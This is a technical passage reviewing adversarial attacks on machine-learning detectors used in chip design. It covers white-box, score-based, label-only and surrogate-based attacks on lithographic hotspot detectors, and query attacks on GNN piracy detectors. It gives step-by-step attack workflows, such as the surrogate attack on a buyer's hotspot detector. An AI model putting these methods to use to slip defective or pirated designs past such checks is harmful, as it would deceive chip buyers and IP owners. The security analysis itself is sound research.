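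Balkanski and colleagues began with an attack almost identical to Liu and colleagues', except that it flips single pixels. On images of digits, it fooled a network in 80% of cases by changing at most 7 of 784 pixels. They then reduced the testing further with two shortcuts. Each round first tests the neighbours of the last changed pixel and any pixels that had a large effect earlier. If flipping one of these lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, the program keeps that change without testing the rest.

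The second shortcut suits SRAFs better because the spacing rule blocks the positions right next to a new SRAF. An attacker could test all 1,600 candidates in the first round and only the best 180 of those in later rounds. The saving depends on how much each new SRAF changes the effects of the others.

Balkanski and colleagues also attacked commercial software, which is encouraging for using this kind of search on closed EDA tools. They licensed check-reading systems that major US banks use and that return confidence scores. To change the amount, the attack had to make two classifiers, one for the figures and one for the words, read the same wrong amount. It succeeded on 19 of 111 checks. The high-confidence successes took an average of 1,615 queries on the figures and 8,757 on the words.

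*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines queries with a surrogate model. It uses the surrogate's gradient to choose which pixels to test first and the target's scores to choose which changes to keep. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of shifting the three colours up or down, so one pass over a 32 × 32 photograph takes 8,192 queries.

A similar attack on a hotspot detector would use a surrogate to shortlist SRAFs and query the real detector only about those. If the surrogate ranked SRAFs as well as the real detector's gradient does, the attack would need about 180 queries per SRAF, nearly the same as the white-box attack. A poor surrogate would waste queries, but the attacker would not mistake a failed attack for a successful one, because the real detector would still be used to test the shortlisted SRAFs.

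### Networks A and B

Liu and colleagues randomly split their 10,403 clips into 8,000 for training (2,774 of them hotspots) and 2,403 for testing (841 of them hotspots). They trained two convolutional networks on the same clips. Network A has nine layers, four of them convolutional, and Network B has fifteen, nine of them convolutional. Liu and colleagues expected the deeper network to be harder to fool because earlier research on photographs had suggested this.

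Neither detector was very accurate. Network A found 71% of the test hotspots and Network B 72%, and each wrongly flagged 28% of the clean clips. Even without an attack, both missed more than a quarter of the hotspots. Liu and colleagues had copied the design and training method of a published detector that had performed better, and they attribute the difference to the new dataset. Accuracy on the training and test clips differed by less than 3 percentage points, so the networks had not simply memorised their training data.

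Liu and colleagues' experiment on the 2012 contest data suggests that accuracy alone gives little protection, though such weak detectors might be unusually easy to fool. Their network, which was similar to Network A, found 92.7% of the hotspots and correctly passed 98.5% of the clean clips, but the black-box attack fooled it on 127 of 164 hotspots (77.4%).

In that experiment, the attacker added shapes that would print, such as squares and zigzags, instead of SRAFs. These shapes covered 2.1% of the clip on average, a much larger change than the SRAFs made. Liu and colleagues could not simulate the altered clips and ran no gradient attack on this detector, so the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks uses only Networks A and B.

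### Success rates before and after simulation

The white-box attack used 500 hotspots that the detector had classified correctly. The black-box attack was slower, so Liu and colleagues ran it on only 150. The verified success rate below is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks in which the altered clip was still a hotspot in simulation.

| | White-box, Network A | Black-box, Network A | White-box, Network B | Black-box, Network B |
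|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips attacked | 500 | 150 | 500 | 150 |
| Attack success rate | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Average SRAFs added | 5.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Average area added | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fooled clips still hotspots | 84.4% | 86.7% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Verified success rate | 84.1% | 86.4% | 66.2% | 72.7% |

The black-box figure of 99.7% for Network A can't be right for 150 clips, since one failure would give 99.3% and none would give 100%. There were probably no failures, because the simulation result of 86.7% matches 130 of 150 clips but no whole number out of 149. The verified success rate would then be 86.7% instead of 86.4%. The same 99.7% appears in Liu and colleagues' 2019 preprint, so the error predates the journal version.

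The white-box percentages don't exactly match a total of 500 clips either. Liu and colleagues report 498 successes on Network A, which is 99.6%, and no whole number of successes out of 500 gives 85.5%. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

On Network A, both attacks fooled the detector almost every time, and the black-box attack needed about one fewer SRAF. On Network B, the black-box attack also succeeded more often, by 7.8 percentage points before simulation and 6.5 points after it.

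All four success rates fell when the clips were simulated, and they fell more on Network B. Liu and colleagues take the lower verified rates as a sign that the deeper network is more robust. The extra SRAFs may also have contributed, since each one changes the light and could repair the clip by accident. Network B may also have learned more of the physics, so that SRAFs that lowered its hotspot probability were more likely to improve the printing. Simulating the clips after each added SRAF would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report only the final results.

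### Queries and time

Multiplying the network runs per SRAF by the average number of SRAFs gives a rough total for each clip.

| | White-box, Network A | Black-box, Network A | White-box, Network B | Black-box, Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network runs per SRAF | 181 | about 1,600 | 181 | about 1,600 |
| Network runs per clip | about 960 | about 6,600 | about 1,500 | about 11,700 |
| Average time per clip | 8.6 s | 350.5 s | 45.1 s | 677.3 s |
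| Time divided by runs | 9 ms | 53 ms | 30 ms | 58 ms |

These totals are approximate because the number of legal candidates varies between clips and falls as each clip fills up. If the average SRAF counts leave out failed attacks, which use all 20, the true totals for Network B are higher.

On Network A, the black-box attack needed about seven times as many runs as the white-box attack and took 41 times as long. On Network B, it needed about eight times as many runs and took 15 times as long. Liu and colleagues summarise the difference as "10×", which is lower than both time ratios and closer to the ratio of runs per SRAF, which is about nine.

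The paper attributes the longer black-box times to the number of queries, but that explains only part of the difference, because each black-box run also took longer than a white-box run. This may be because the white-box program calculates the DCT inside the network, while the black-box program calculates it separately before each query. That would fit the fact that the time per black-box run is nearly the same for both networks, although Network B has many more layers.

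If so, better programming could remove much of the delay. An SRAF touches at most four of a clip's 400 blocks, so the attacker could recalculate only those blocks' coefficients and reuse the rest. This would not reduce the number of queries, which is likely to matter more than computing time to an attacker who queries someone else's detector. The white-box attacker needs no such queries.

The advantage of gradients is clearest when both attacks have the same number of runs. In 1,600 runs, the black-box attack places one SRAF, which was enough for about 18% of its successes on Network A and 11% on Network B. The white-box attack can place eight SRAFs in the same number of runs. Half of its successes on Network A needed four or fewer, and half of those on Network B needed seven or fewer. After 1,600 runs, the white-box attack had fooled Network B on more than 40% of the clips, compared with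 about 10% for the black-box attack.

A black-box search that tested fewer candidates would narrow the gap. If the attacker tested all the candidates in the first round and only the best 180 in later rounds, an average clip would take about 2,200 queries on Network A and 2,700 on Network B. These estimates assume the attack would still need the same number of SRAFs, which is optimistic because some candidates become useful only after others are in place.

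### Why the exhaustive search did better on Network B

The exhaustive search always finds the best next SRAF, but the white-box attack misses it whenever it is not among the 180 candidates shortlisted using the gradient.

In the first round, both attacks start from the same clip, and the black-box attack's exhaustive search tests every SRAF on the white-box shortlist and more. It therefore fools the detector with one SRAF whenever the white-box attack can. On Network A, about 18% of the black-box successes needed only one SRAF, compared with 13% of the white-box successes. If the two samples of clips were similar, the shortlist left out the SRAF that worked in roughly a quarter of the cases where one was enough.

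Most clips needed far fewer than the 20 SRAFs allowed for Network A, so the white-box attack could make up for a slightly worse choice by adding one more, with little effect on its success rate. Attacks on Network B needed more SRAFs, so weak choices could accumulate over more rounds and were more likely to use up the allowance. The gradient may also rank candidates less accurately in a deeper network, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this for either network.

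On photographs, black-box attacks can beat gradient attacks for a different reason: some defended networks have misleading gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such network. At one noise limit, it classified 36.0% of images correctly after a standard gradient attack with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack. Networks A and B had no such defence.

An attacker with the weights could also combine the two methods by running the gradient attack first, then the exhaustive search only on the clips where the gradient attack failed. This would fool the network on every clip where the exhaustive search alone succeeds, and possibly on more. On Network B, about 15% of clips would need the exhaustive search. At the average times that Liu and colleagues report, the combination would take about 143 seconds per clip instead of 677, though probably somewhat longer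 because the remaining clips would be the difficult ones.

### Unequal samples and greedy choices

Liu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 150 clips for the black-box attack, or whether these were among the 500 in the white-box test. If the 150 were easier to attack, that would explain part of the black-box advantage. Running both attacks on the same 150 clips would have ruled this out and shown which clips each attack failed on.

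Even if both samples were random, 150 clips leave considerable uncertainty. The 7.8-point difference in attack success rate on Network B has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, which is fairly good evidence that the black-box attack fooled the network more often. The 6.5-point difference in verified success rate is smaller than its margin of about 8 points, so the evidence that the black-box attack hid more real hotspots is weak.

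Liu and colleagues also overstate the query-based approach when they write that it guarantees the highest possible success rate for a given grid of positions. It guarantees the best choice only for the next SRAF. Suppose that a clip has a hotspot probability of 0.80. SRAF D alone would lower it to 0.65, E to 0.74 and F to 0.75, so the search inserts D. Suppose also that E and F together would lower the probability to 0.45, but the best SRAF to add after D lowers it only to 0.55. The search then needs a third SRAF when two would have been enough.

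After the first round, the two attacks have usually changed the clip in different ways, so the white-box attack can succeed on a clip where the exhaustive search fails. Testing every pair of SRAFs would find combinations like E and F, but with 1,600 candidates it would take about 1.3 million queries. Keeping the five best clips after each round instead of one would take fewer, though still about five times as many as the exhaustive search for each SRAF after the first. Liu and colleagues tested neither option, so the highest success rate an attacker could reach on Network B with 20 SRAFs is unknown, with or without the weights.

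## Attacks with labels only or with no access to the detector

The greedy search depends on measuring how much each SRAF lowers the hotspot probability. An attacker who sees only labels has no basis for choosing among SRAFs that leave the clip classified as "hotspot".

Trying each of the roughly 1,640 candidates once is still worthwhile. A single SRAF was enough in more than a tenth of Liu and colleagues' successful black-box attacks, and an attacker who sees only labels could find the same SRAFs.

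For the remaining clips, the attacker has to test combinations without guidance. The 1,640 candidates form about 1.34 million pairs, slightly fewer once the spacing rule excludes neighbours. At 53 milliseconds per query, the average for the black-box attack on Network A, testing every pair would take about 20 hours per clip. The average attack on Network A needed four SRAFs, and testing even every set of three would take more than a year per clip.

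These totals are worst cases. If one pair in a thousand fooled the detector, an attacker testing pairs at random would need about a thousand queries on average. Liu and colleagues don't report how common such pairs are.

### Starting from a wrong answer

Attacks on photographs avoid this problem by starting from an image that the network already puts in a different class from the original. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), can start from a picture of something else and move it towards the original in steps. Each step combines a small random shift with a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the step if the network still gives the wrong class, and otherwise tries another. The image moves along the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, until it looks almost the same as the original.

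The attacker can find the boundary by bisection. Let $x$ be the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the misclassified starting image. A blend of the two is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\tilde{x}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network classifies the blend correctly at $t=0$ and incorrectly at $t=1$, so the label must change somewhere in between. The attacker submits the blend at $t=0.5$ and keeps whichever half of the range has different labels at its two ends. Repeating this step for ten queries locates a point where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the distance between the images.

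Many of the Boundary Attack's queries produce a rejected step and nothing else. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes better use of them by estimating the direction in which the boundary lies. From a point $x_t$ on the boundary, it makes $B$ small random shifts $\delta u_b$ and records $\phi = 1$ if the network gets the shifted image wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it gets it right. In its simplest form, the estimate is

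$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

The attack averages the shifts, adding those that lead into the wrong-class region and subtracting the others, so the average points roughly straight into that region. It then takes a step in this direction and bisects back towards the original.

A two-dimensional example shows why stepping away from the boundary helps the attack get closer to the original. Suppose the boundary is the horizontal axis, the network is wrong everywhere above it, and the original image is at $(0,-1)$. The attack has reached $(3,0)$, at a distance of 3.16. It steps up to $(3,1)$ and heads straight for the original, crossing the boundary at $(1.5,0)$, at a distance of 1.80. Another round reduces the distance to 1.25, compared with the smallest possible distance of 1.

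Close to the boundary, labels are surprisingly informative. If the boundary is nearly flat and the image has $d$ adjustable values, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true direction is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B/\pi}{2B/\pi + d}}$$

For the 12,800 inputs of Network A and 1,600 queries, this is 0.27. The score-based estimate described earlier reached about 0.24 with the same number of queries, because it used two per direction. With one query per direction, it would reach about 0.33. So an attacker who is already on the boundary loses little by seeing only labels. Most of the disadvantage comes from having to find the boundary first and return to it after every step.

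The Boundary Attack needs many queries to produce images close to the original photographs. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) measured a median distance of 45.1 after 1,000 queries, 11.5 after 5,000 and 4.3 after 10,000. When four surrogate models were used to guide the search directions, the distances fell to 7.6, 1.0 and 0.6 at the same query counts.

Later attacks save queries in other ways. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary along either. It submits one image along each direction, both at the same distance from the original, and if only one fools the network, that image's direction is better. Other attacks search fewer dimensions. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes one that estimates directions only among low frequencies. Networks A and B already discard the high frequencies, so part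 of this reduction is built into them.

### Removing SRAFs from a crowded layout

The attacker has to start from the flawed clip itself, with enough SRAFs added to change the label, and can then move back towards the original by removing them. A different clip that the detector passes can't be the starting point, because its vias would be in different places. The attacker also can't blend two layouts, because a halfway blend would contain SRAFs that are 50% present.

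In a hypothetical example, an attacker adds 64 SRAFs to a clip and the detector labels it "non-hotspot". The detector gives this label whenever SRAFs 10 and 50 are both present, but the attacker doesn't know that. The attacker tries removing blocks of 32 SRAFs, then blocks of 16, and so on, restoring any block whose removal changes the label back to "hotspot".

| Block size | Blocks removed for good | SRAFs left | Queries |
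|---|---|---|---|
| Starting clip | – | 64 | 1 |
| 32 | None | 64 | 2 |
| 16 | 17–32, 33–48 | 32 | 4 |
| 8 | 1–8, 57–64 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 13–16, 53–56 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 11–12, 51–52 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9, 49 | 2 | 4 |

The search finds the two SRAFs in 23 queries, while removing the 64 SRAFs one at a time would take 65, including the first. Halving saves fewer queries when the disguise needs more SRAFs. If it needed seven, the search could take up to 57 queries, hardly fewer than testing each SRAF separately.

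Each method uses far fewer queries than the exhaustive score-based search, which averaged about 6,600 per clip on Network A. But the comparison leaves out the work of finding the crowded clip, and the search can only choose among the 64 SRAFs that the attacker added, which may not include the best one.

A real detector will not follow such a simple rule. Some of the added SRAFs will raise the hotspot probability, and the effect of removing one will depend on which others are present. The final clip still fools the detector, because the attacker checks the label after every removal, but a different order of removals might have left fewer SRAFs. An SRAF that was necessary early may also become unnecessary later, so the remaining ones are worth testing again at the end.

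To choose SRAFs more cleverly, the attacker can copy HopSkipJumpAttack's averaging. The attacker submits clips that each contain a random selection of the added SRAFs, adjusting the size of the selection until about half of the clips come back as "non-hotspot". The estimated effect of SRAF $i$ is then

$$\hat e_i = (\text{share of non-hotspots with } i) - (\text{share of non-hotspots without } i)$$

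With 400 such clips, each estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify the strongest SRAFs but not to rank the weak ones. The attacker could keep the strongest few and test whether they are enough on their own.

### When no starting clip exists

On a layout, the hard part of the attack is finding the starting clip, which has the same vias as the original. If simulation confirms that this clip still has the defect, the attacker has already hidden a hotspot, and removing SRAFs only makes the change less conspicuous. For a photograph, a starting image is trivial to find, but it is not yet an attack because anyone can see that it shows something else.

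There may be no crowded version of the clip that the detector labels "non-hotspot". Sixty-four SRAFs of the smallest size cover 2.6% of the clip, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% in Liu and colleagues' attacks. A detector might classify anything so crowded as a hotspot, particularly if its clean training clips included nothing similar. If it labels every crowded version "hotspot", the attacker has no boundary to bisect and nothing to average, and can only guess.

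Even if a crowded clip passes, the added SRAFs may have repaired it, so the attacker would have to simulate it to check. The attacker would also have to simulate the final clip, because each SRAF removal changes the light again. A supplier with a simulator can run both checks without using any queries.

If adding SRAFs at random fails, the attacker can try fewer of them or remove some already in the clip, as Yang and colleagues' gradient attack does. Some clips may have no small set that works. Even with scores, the exhaustive search, which was limited to 20 SRAFs, failed on 6.7% of clips on Network B. A surrogate model is probably the best source of starting clips, because the attacker can use its gradients to choose the SRAFs and then query the real detector for a single label.

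### Labels from graph classifiers

Label-only (hard-label) attacks on graph neural networks also exist, and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites an earlier one. Results from 2025 or 2026 on label-only attacks against whole-graph classification, the task most like detecting piracy, are hard to find.

Recent work on graphs uses "black-box" for different kinds of access. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) trains a program to insert malicious nodes into a graph, choosing each node's features and connections together. Lan and Yuan report that it clearly outperforms earlier black-box node-injection attacks. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses no outputs from the target. The attacker sees only the immediate neighbourhoods of the nodes under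 attack, and their features and true labels. The attacker trains a surrogate on this fragment and uses its gradients to choose which connections to rewire. The attack achieved competitive success rates against five types of network and three defences.

Neither attack would work directly on a netlist. Gohil and colleagues give the example of adding one edge to an adder's graph, which changes the circuit's function and connects two outputs to the same gate input. A netlist attacker has to use replacements that preserve the logic. *R-HTDetector* (Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues, 2022), a study of Trojan detection, lists several, including splitting a gate into multiple gates and putting two inverters on a wire.

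The same backward search suits replacements like these, because each one can be undone separately. The attacker would make hundreds of them in a stolen circuit until the detector no longer recognised it, then undo them in blocks as long as the circuit stayed unrecognised. The replacements never change the circuit's function, so the attacker does not need to simulate printing. Undoing them would recover much of the added circuit area. A starting circuit is probably easier to find than a starting clip, because an attacker can restructure an entire netlist but can add SRAFs only where there is space.

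Gohil and colleagues attacked the piracy detector GNN4IP with a program that received only one verdict after each series of five rewrites, yet 89% of the series produced a circuit that evaded detection. A program can learn from such sparse feedback only if some of its early attempts succeed by chance. Each rewrite rebuilt the whole circuit, which probably made early successes much more common than single small edits would have.

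### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker who can't query the detector has to build the adversarial example against a surrogate model and deliver it without testing it on the detector. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls this a transfer-based attack.

For a lithographic hotspot detector, the attack would go as follows:

1. Generate layout clips under the relevant design rules, and label them with a lithography simulator.
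2. Train a network on them, preferably with the architecture and input features that the target is likely to use.
3. Run a gradient attack on the surrogate to choose SRAFs for the flawed clip.
4. Simulate the altered clip to check that it still has the defect.
5. Deliver the block to the buyer.

The first step is possible because a chip designer can use the simulator to calculate whether a clip will print, as Liu and colleagues did to label their training clips. An attacker imitating a face-recognition system might need labels from the system itself. The designer still needs a model of the buyer's manufacturing process and the same definition of a hotspot as the detector. For example, the surrogate would learn a different boundary if the limit were 3 nm instead of 2 nm.

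Congestion labels are much harder to obtain. In *The Dark Side*, a study of security in machine learning for EDA, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) estimate that producing one complete layout of a design with more than a million gates easily takes over a day. A thousand labelled examples would occupy dozens of machines for months, and the attacker would also need software licences and experienced engineers.

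An attacker with query access can avoid producing labels by using the target's predictions instead. Xie and colleagues tested this on a congestion predictor, using 7,131 placements of 74 designs. They trained the target on 40% of the data and gave the attacker a different 40% without labels. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen congested location above a randomly chosen uncongested one.

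| Model | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 40% of the data, true labels | 0.806 |
| Attacker's baseline | 10%, true labels | 0.765 |
| Surrogate | 40%, labels from the target | 0.796 |
| Surrogate with extra data | 40%, labels from the target, plus 10%, true labels | 0.811 |

The surrogate was almost as accurate as the target, even though it was trained without any true labels. Training it took about 2,850 queries if the attacker submitted each placement once, and each query returned a prediction for every location on the chip. A two-class hotspot detector that returned only labels would give one answer per clip, so copying it would probably take more queries.

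Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether a competitor could steal a model's commercial value, and accuracy is the right measure for that. It is a much weaker measure of whether the surrogate would help someone fool the target, because two models with the same AUC can make mistakes on different inputs.

A surrogate must share the target's mistakes to be useful to an attacker. If its answers always matched the simulator's, the attacker could get a hotspot clip classified as "non-hotspot" only by repairing it, and would learn nothing about fooling the target. Training on the target's answers, including the wrong ones, should therefore produce a more useful surrogate than training on the same clips with labels from a simulator. An attacker who cannot query the target has to hope that similar training leads to similar mistakes.

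### What governs transfer

Shared training data is one reason two models make the same mistakes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes transfer between models trained on the same dataset or on different parts of it, between different kinds of model, and even between models that do different tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) adds that transfer can occur between models trained on different datasets. One proposed explanation it cites is that different models learn to rely on the same patterns in the data, which predict the right answer but are easily disturbed. For hotspots, such a pattern might be a typical arrangement of SRAFs around vias that print badly. If two detectors both learned the arrangement instead of the optics, a few extra SRAFs would mislead both.

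The same review reports that adversarial examples transfer readily when the attacker accepts any wrong class, but rarely when the attacker wants a specific one. This favours attacks on hotspot detectors, because each input has only one wrong class.

The surrogate's architecture also matters. *RAID* (2025) made adversarial images for each of seven detectors of AI-generated images, which also choose between two classes, and tested them on the other six. Images made for a single detector transferred mainly to detectors from the same family of architectures. Those made for one detector fooled the others at most 34.5% of the time, and those made for another, which examines pictures in patches, at most 18.5%. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of network may therefore fail on most clips. As its subtitle indicates, *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models are better for making attacks,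 so the surrogate's training method may matter too.

Input features are likely to be especially important for chip layouts. Networks A and B both receive low-frequency DCT coefficients, so a new SRAF changes their inputs in almost the same way. A detector that reads the full image, or a netlist classifier that uses different gate features, could respond quite differently to the same edit. Research groups often reuse published designs, which may help the attacker. For example, Liu and colleagues built their detector on the same earlier one as Yang and colleagues.

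To improve the odds of fooling the target, an attacker relying on transfer should also keep adding SRAFs after the surrogate's classification has changed, even though each one makes the alteration more visible and could repair the defect. Liu and colleagues' gradient attack ends as soon as the detector's hotspot probability falls to 0.5 or below, so many of its clips have probably only just crossed the boundary. If the target's probability differs from the surrogate's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15, a clip at 0.49 on the surrogate would fool the target about 53% of the time, and a clip at 0.20 about 98% of the time. These figures are too optimistic, because the attack selects SRAFs for their large effect on the surrogate, and they will usually have less effect on the target.

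An attacker who can't query the detector can't check beforehand whether an example will fool it. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that someone with only one chance needs to be certain that an example will transfer, which an average success rate over many examples can't provide. A supplier's position is worse if a block has several hotspots. If each of ten hotspots has an independent 90% chance of passing, the whole block would pass 35% of the time. At 50% each, it would pass about once in a thousand attempts. The supplier's task would be much easier if the buyer tolerated a few flagged regions.

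### No direct test in chip design

No published EDA experiment appears to measure a strictly label-only attack or to test whether designs made to fool one detector also fool another, though several studies come close.

Yang and colleagues claim that adversarial examples transfer, but they base this on research on other kinds of data and report no transfer test of their own. Xie and colleagues also state that examples made on a surrogate remain effective against the target. They built a congestion surrogate and separately ran gradient attacks on congestion and hotspot models, but did not use a surrogate to attack its target.

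The program in *NetDeTox* queries each detector and adapts the circuit to that detector's scores. The paper claims transferability across several GNN architectures, but its results show only that the method works on different detectors. They don't show that a circuit made for one detector would fool another.

Hasegawa and colleagues come closer to testing transfer. They say in their setup that the attacker makes adversarial Trojans using the undefended detector, which would make the test on their defended detector a test of transfer. But they say in their results that they attacked each detector with examples made for that detector. Because the two descriptions disagree, their figures don't establish whether the attack transfers.

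In *TrojanWhisper*, Badawy (2024) gave altered Trojan code to three large language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro still found every Trojan, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each found 85.7%. The changes were not designed to fool a particular model, so the experiment measures general robustness, not whether attacks transfer between models.

Networks A and B would be well suited to the missing experiment. They share their training data and nearly all their input features but differ in depth, and the gradient attack on Network A produced 498 clips that it misclassified. Testing these on Network B would take one query per clip. A low success rate would be a serious problem for query-free attacks, since a real attacker is unlikely to have a surrogate so similar to the target.

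The test should count only hotspots that both networks originally detect, because some clips made for Network A would otherwise pass only because Network B had never detected the original hotspots. The two networks detect 71% and 72% of the 841 test hotspots, so at least 43% of the hotspots, or about 360, are detected by both. As a control, the researchers should also add the same number of SRAFs to these clips at random and measure how often these additions change Network B's classification.

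## Query attacks on netlist classifiers

Gradients give less help against a netlist classifier than against a hotspot detector, because almost any single change to a netlist's wiring changes what the circuit does. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1, or when $c$ and $d$ are both 1:

$$F = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } (c \text{ AND } d)$$

An attacker with a GNN's weights can calculate how a small change in the strength of each connection would affect the GNN's output, and might decide from this to delete the wire from $b$. The circuit would then compute $a$ OR ($c$ AND $d$), which is wrong for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, so a pirate would have a broken copy.

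A legal rewrite usually changes several gates and wires together. For example, the function above is the same as

$$F = (a \text{ NAND } b) \text{ NAND } (c \text{ NAND } d)$$

The rewritten circuit still has three gates, but each has a new type, so the GNN starts from different features at every node. Many other rewrites add gates, and the gradient for the original graph has no entries for them.

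The problem is worse when a detector works from summary features. The Trojan detector that Hasegawa and colleagues studied describes each wire by up to 51 numbers, such as how many multiplexers lie within three levels of it or how far it is from the nearest flip-flop. Following the gradient might mean reducing the number of multiplexers from 4 to 3.6, which is impossible in a real circuit. Even a list of whole numbers doesn't specify a circuit, let alone one with the right function.

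Attackers therefore choose among rewrites that are sure to preserve the circuit's function, and test the results on the detector. Access to the detector's weights would still help, because the attacker could run these tests privately and might use gradients to rank the rewrites, much as Liu and colleagues ranked SRAFs. The size of that advantage is unknown because there is no gradient attack to compare with the three main query attacks on piracy detection, AttackGNN, NetDeTox and LLMPirate.

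### Lowering a similarity score

All three target the piracy detector GNN4IP, for which *GNN4IP* (2021) reports an accuracy of 96%. The attack studies count a pair of circuits as piracy when the cosine similarity between their vectors is above 0.

In an invented example with vectors of only two numbers, the original circuit has the vector (3, 1). An unaltered copy has the same vector, so the similarity is 1.

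| Version of the copy (invented) | Vector | Similarity to the original | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (3, 1) | 1.00 | Pirated |
| After one rewrite | (1, 2) | 0.71 | Pirated |
| After two rewrites | (−1, 2) | −0.14 | Not pirated |

All three versions compute the same function. If $C$ is the original circuit, $z(C)$ its vector and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ a series of function-preserving rewrites, the attacker wants

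$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_T}\ \mathrm{sim}\Big(z(C),\ z\big(r_T(\cdots r_1(C))\big)\Big)$$

or at least any series that brings the similarity below 0.

### AttackGNN

Gohil and colleagues treat the choice of rewrites as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions one after another. It has these parts:

- The state is a list of 13 counts that describe the current circuit: its inputs, outputs, gates and wires, and the number of gates of each type.
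- An action tells a synthesis tool, the software that builds a netlist from a description of its function, which gate types it may use. There are ten such lists, plus the option of leaving the circuit alone.
- The next state follows automatically, because the tool always builds the same circuit from the same instructions.
- The reward depends on the target's output. For GNN4IP, only a "not pirated" verdict earns one.

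One of the ten lists, for instance, allows two-input AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates but forbids larger ones, so the tool has to rebuild the whole circuit without them.

An earlier version of the program used seven standard optimisation commands from an open-source synthesis tool as its actions. It failed on most circuits because the commands changed them too little. In a test on ten circuits, the program learned to evade GNN4IP within about 1,000 training steps when it used the gate lists, but not when it used the old commands.

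Gohil and colleagues also found that querying the classifier after every rewrite was slow, since each query took at least a few seconds. To save time, they queried it only at the end of each series of five rewrites. The program then completed 13.33 series a minute instead of 3.46, and the share of successful series rose from 77% to 89%. The change also cut the number of queries per series from five to one.

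A single program learns to attack several tools. A four-digit code identifies the tool being attacked. Each tool has its own reward, but the states and actions are the same for all of them. This works because every tool takes a circuit as input, regardless of what it does with that circuit.

### Circuits, training time and queries

Gohil and colleagues attacked four GNN tools, although the study's summary lists 100% success against five. They left out the fifth, a Trojan detector called GNN4TJ, because it flagged every circuit they gave it. For the other four, "100%" means the program found at least one successful rewrite of every circuit or set of circuits.

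| Tool | Its task | Circuits | Gohil and colleagues' criterion for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4IP | Detecting pirated copies | 31 | Similarity below 0 |
| TrojanSAINT | Locating Trojan gates | 16 | Average of true positive and true negative rates below 50% |
| GNN-RE | Identifying what each gate is part of | 24 | At most 25% of gates identified correctly |
| OMLA | Guessing the secret key of a locked circuit | 3,996 versions of 4 circuits | 50% to 55% of key bits guessed correctly |

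The training data for GNN4IP and GNN-RE included the attacked circuits, a setup that Gohil and colleagues consider harder for the attacker. Training the program took 12 hours on 16 processor cores.

*AttackGNN* doesn't state how many queries its attack made. At 13.33 series a minute, 12 hours would allow about 9,600 series with one query each, though the pace probably differed between tools. *NetDeTox* reports needing 227, 273 and 148 times fewer queries than AttackGNN on OMLA, GNN4IP and GNN-RE. Multiplying each ratio by the lowest average query count that *NetDeTox* lists for that tool gives 2,500 queries for AttackGNN in all three cases. Four tools at 2,500 each would make 10,000, close to the first estimate, so 2,500 is probably AttackGNN's total for one tool, not for one circuit.

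Against GNN-RE, Gohil and colleagues allowed only one rewrite per circuit, which gave each circuit just ten possible altered versions. Trying all of them on all 24 circuits would have taken 240 queries and found every successful version, so the learning program was hardly necessary. Against GNN4IP, the attack allowed five rewrites with 11 options each, or 161,051 possible series per circuit, so choosing well could matter more.

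### Rewriting small regions with NetDeTox

AttackGNN rebuilds the whole circuit at every step, which often makes it much larger. The program in *NetDeTox* rewrites one region at a time and keeps track of the area. It reads the target's score after each rewrite, and each round goes as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning program sorts the gates into as many as 24 groups by features such as type and number of connections. It samples 20 gates, favouring groups that have given good results.
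2. A language model picks five of these gates, one of 20 sets of permitted gate types, and how many levels of surrounding logic to include.
3. A synthesis tool rewrites that region with the permitted types.
4. The program checks that the circuit still has the same function. If it doesn't, the language model has to revise its plan.
5. The program queries the target and measures the area, and both results guide the next round.

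The reward gives the target's score three times the weight of the area (1.5 against 0.5).

The study tried six language models on each circuit. Against GNN4IP, 168 of the 186 circuit-model pairs (90.3%) succeeded, meaning they reached a similarity of 0 or below. Against GNN-RE, 141 of 144 pairs met the 25% limit that Gohil and colleagues used. Against OMLA, 23 of 24 pairs brought the share of correct key bits to about 50%.

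The 90.3% and AttackGNN's 100% measure different things. AttackGNN needed only one successful attempt per circuit. An attacker with access to all six language models could also keep the best result for each circuit, and would fail only on circuits where every model failed.

On GNN4IP, NetDeTox averaged from 9.2 queries per circuit with DeepSeek-V3 to 23.5 with GPT-5. If AttackGNN made 2,500 queries for all 31 circuits, it needed about 80 per circuit. NetDeTox would then have used between 3 and 9 times fewer queries, well below the reported factor of 273.

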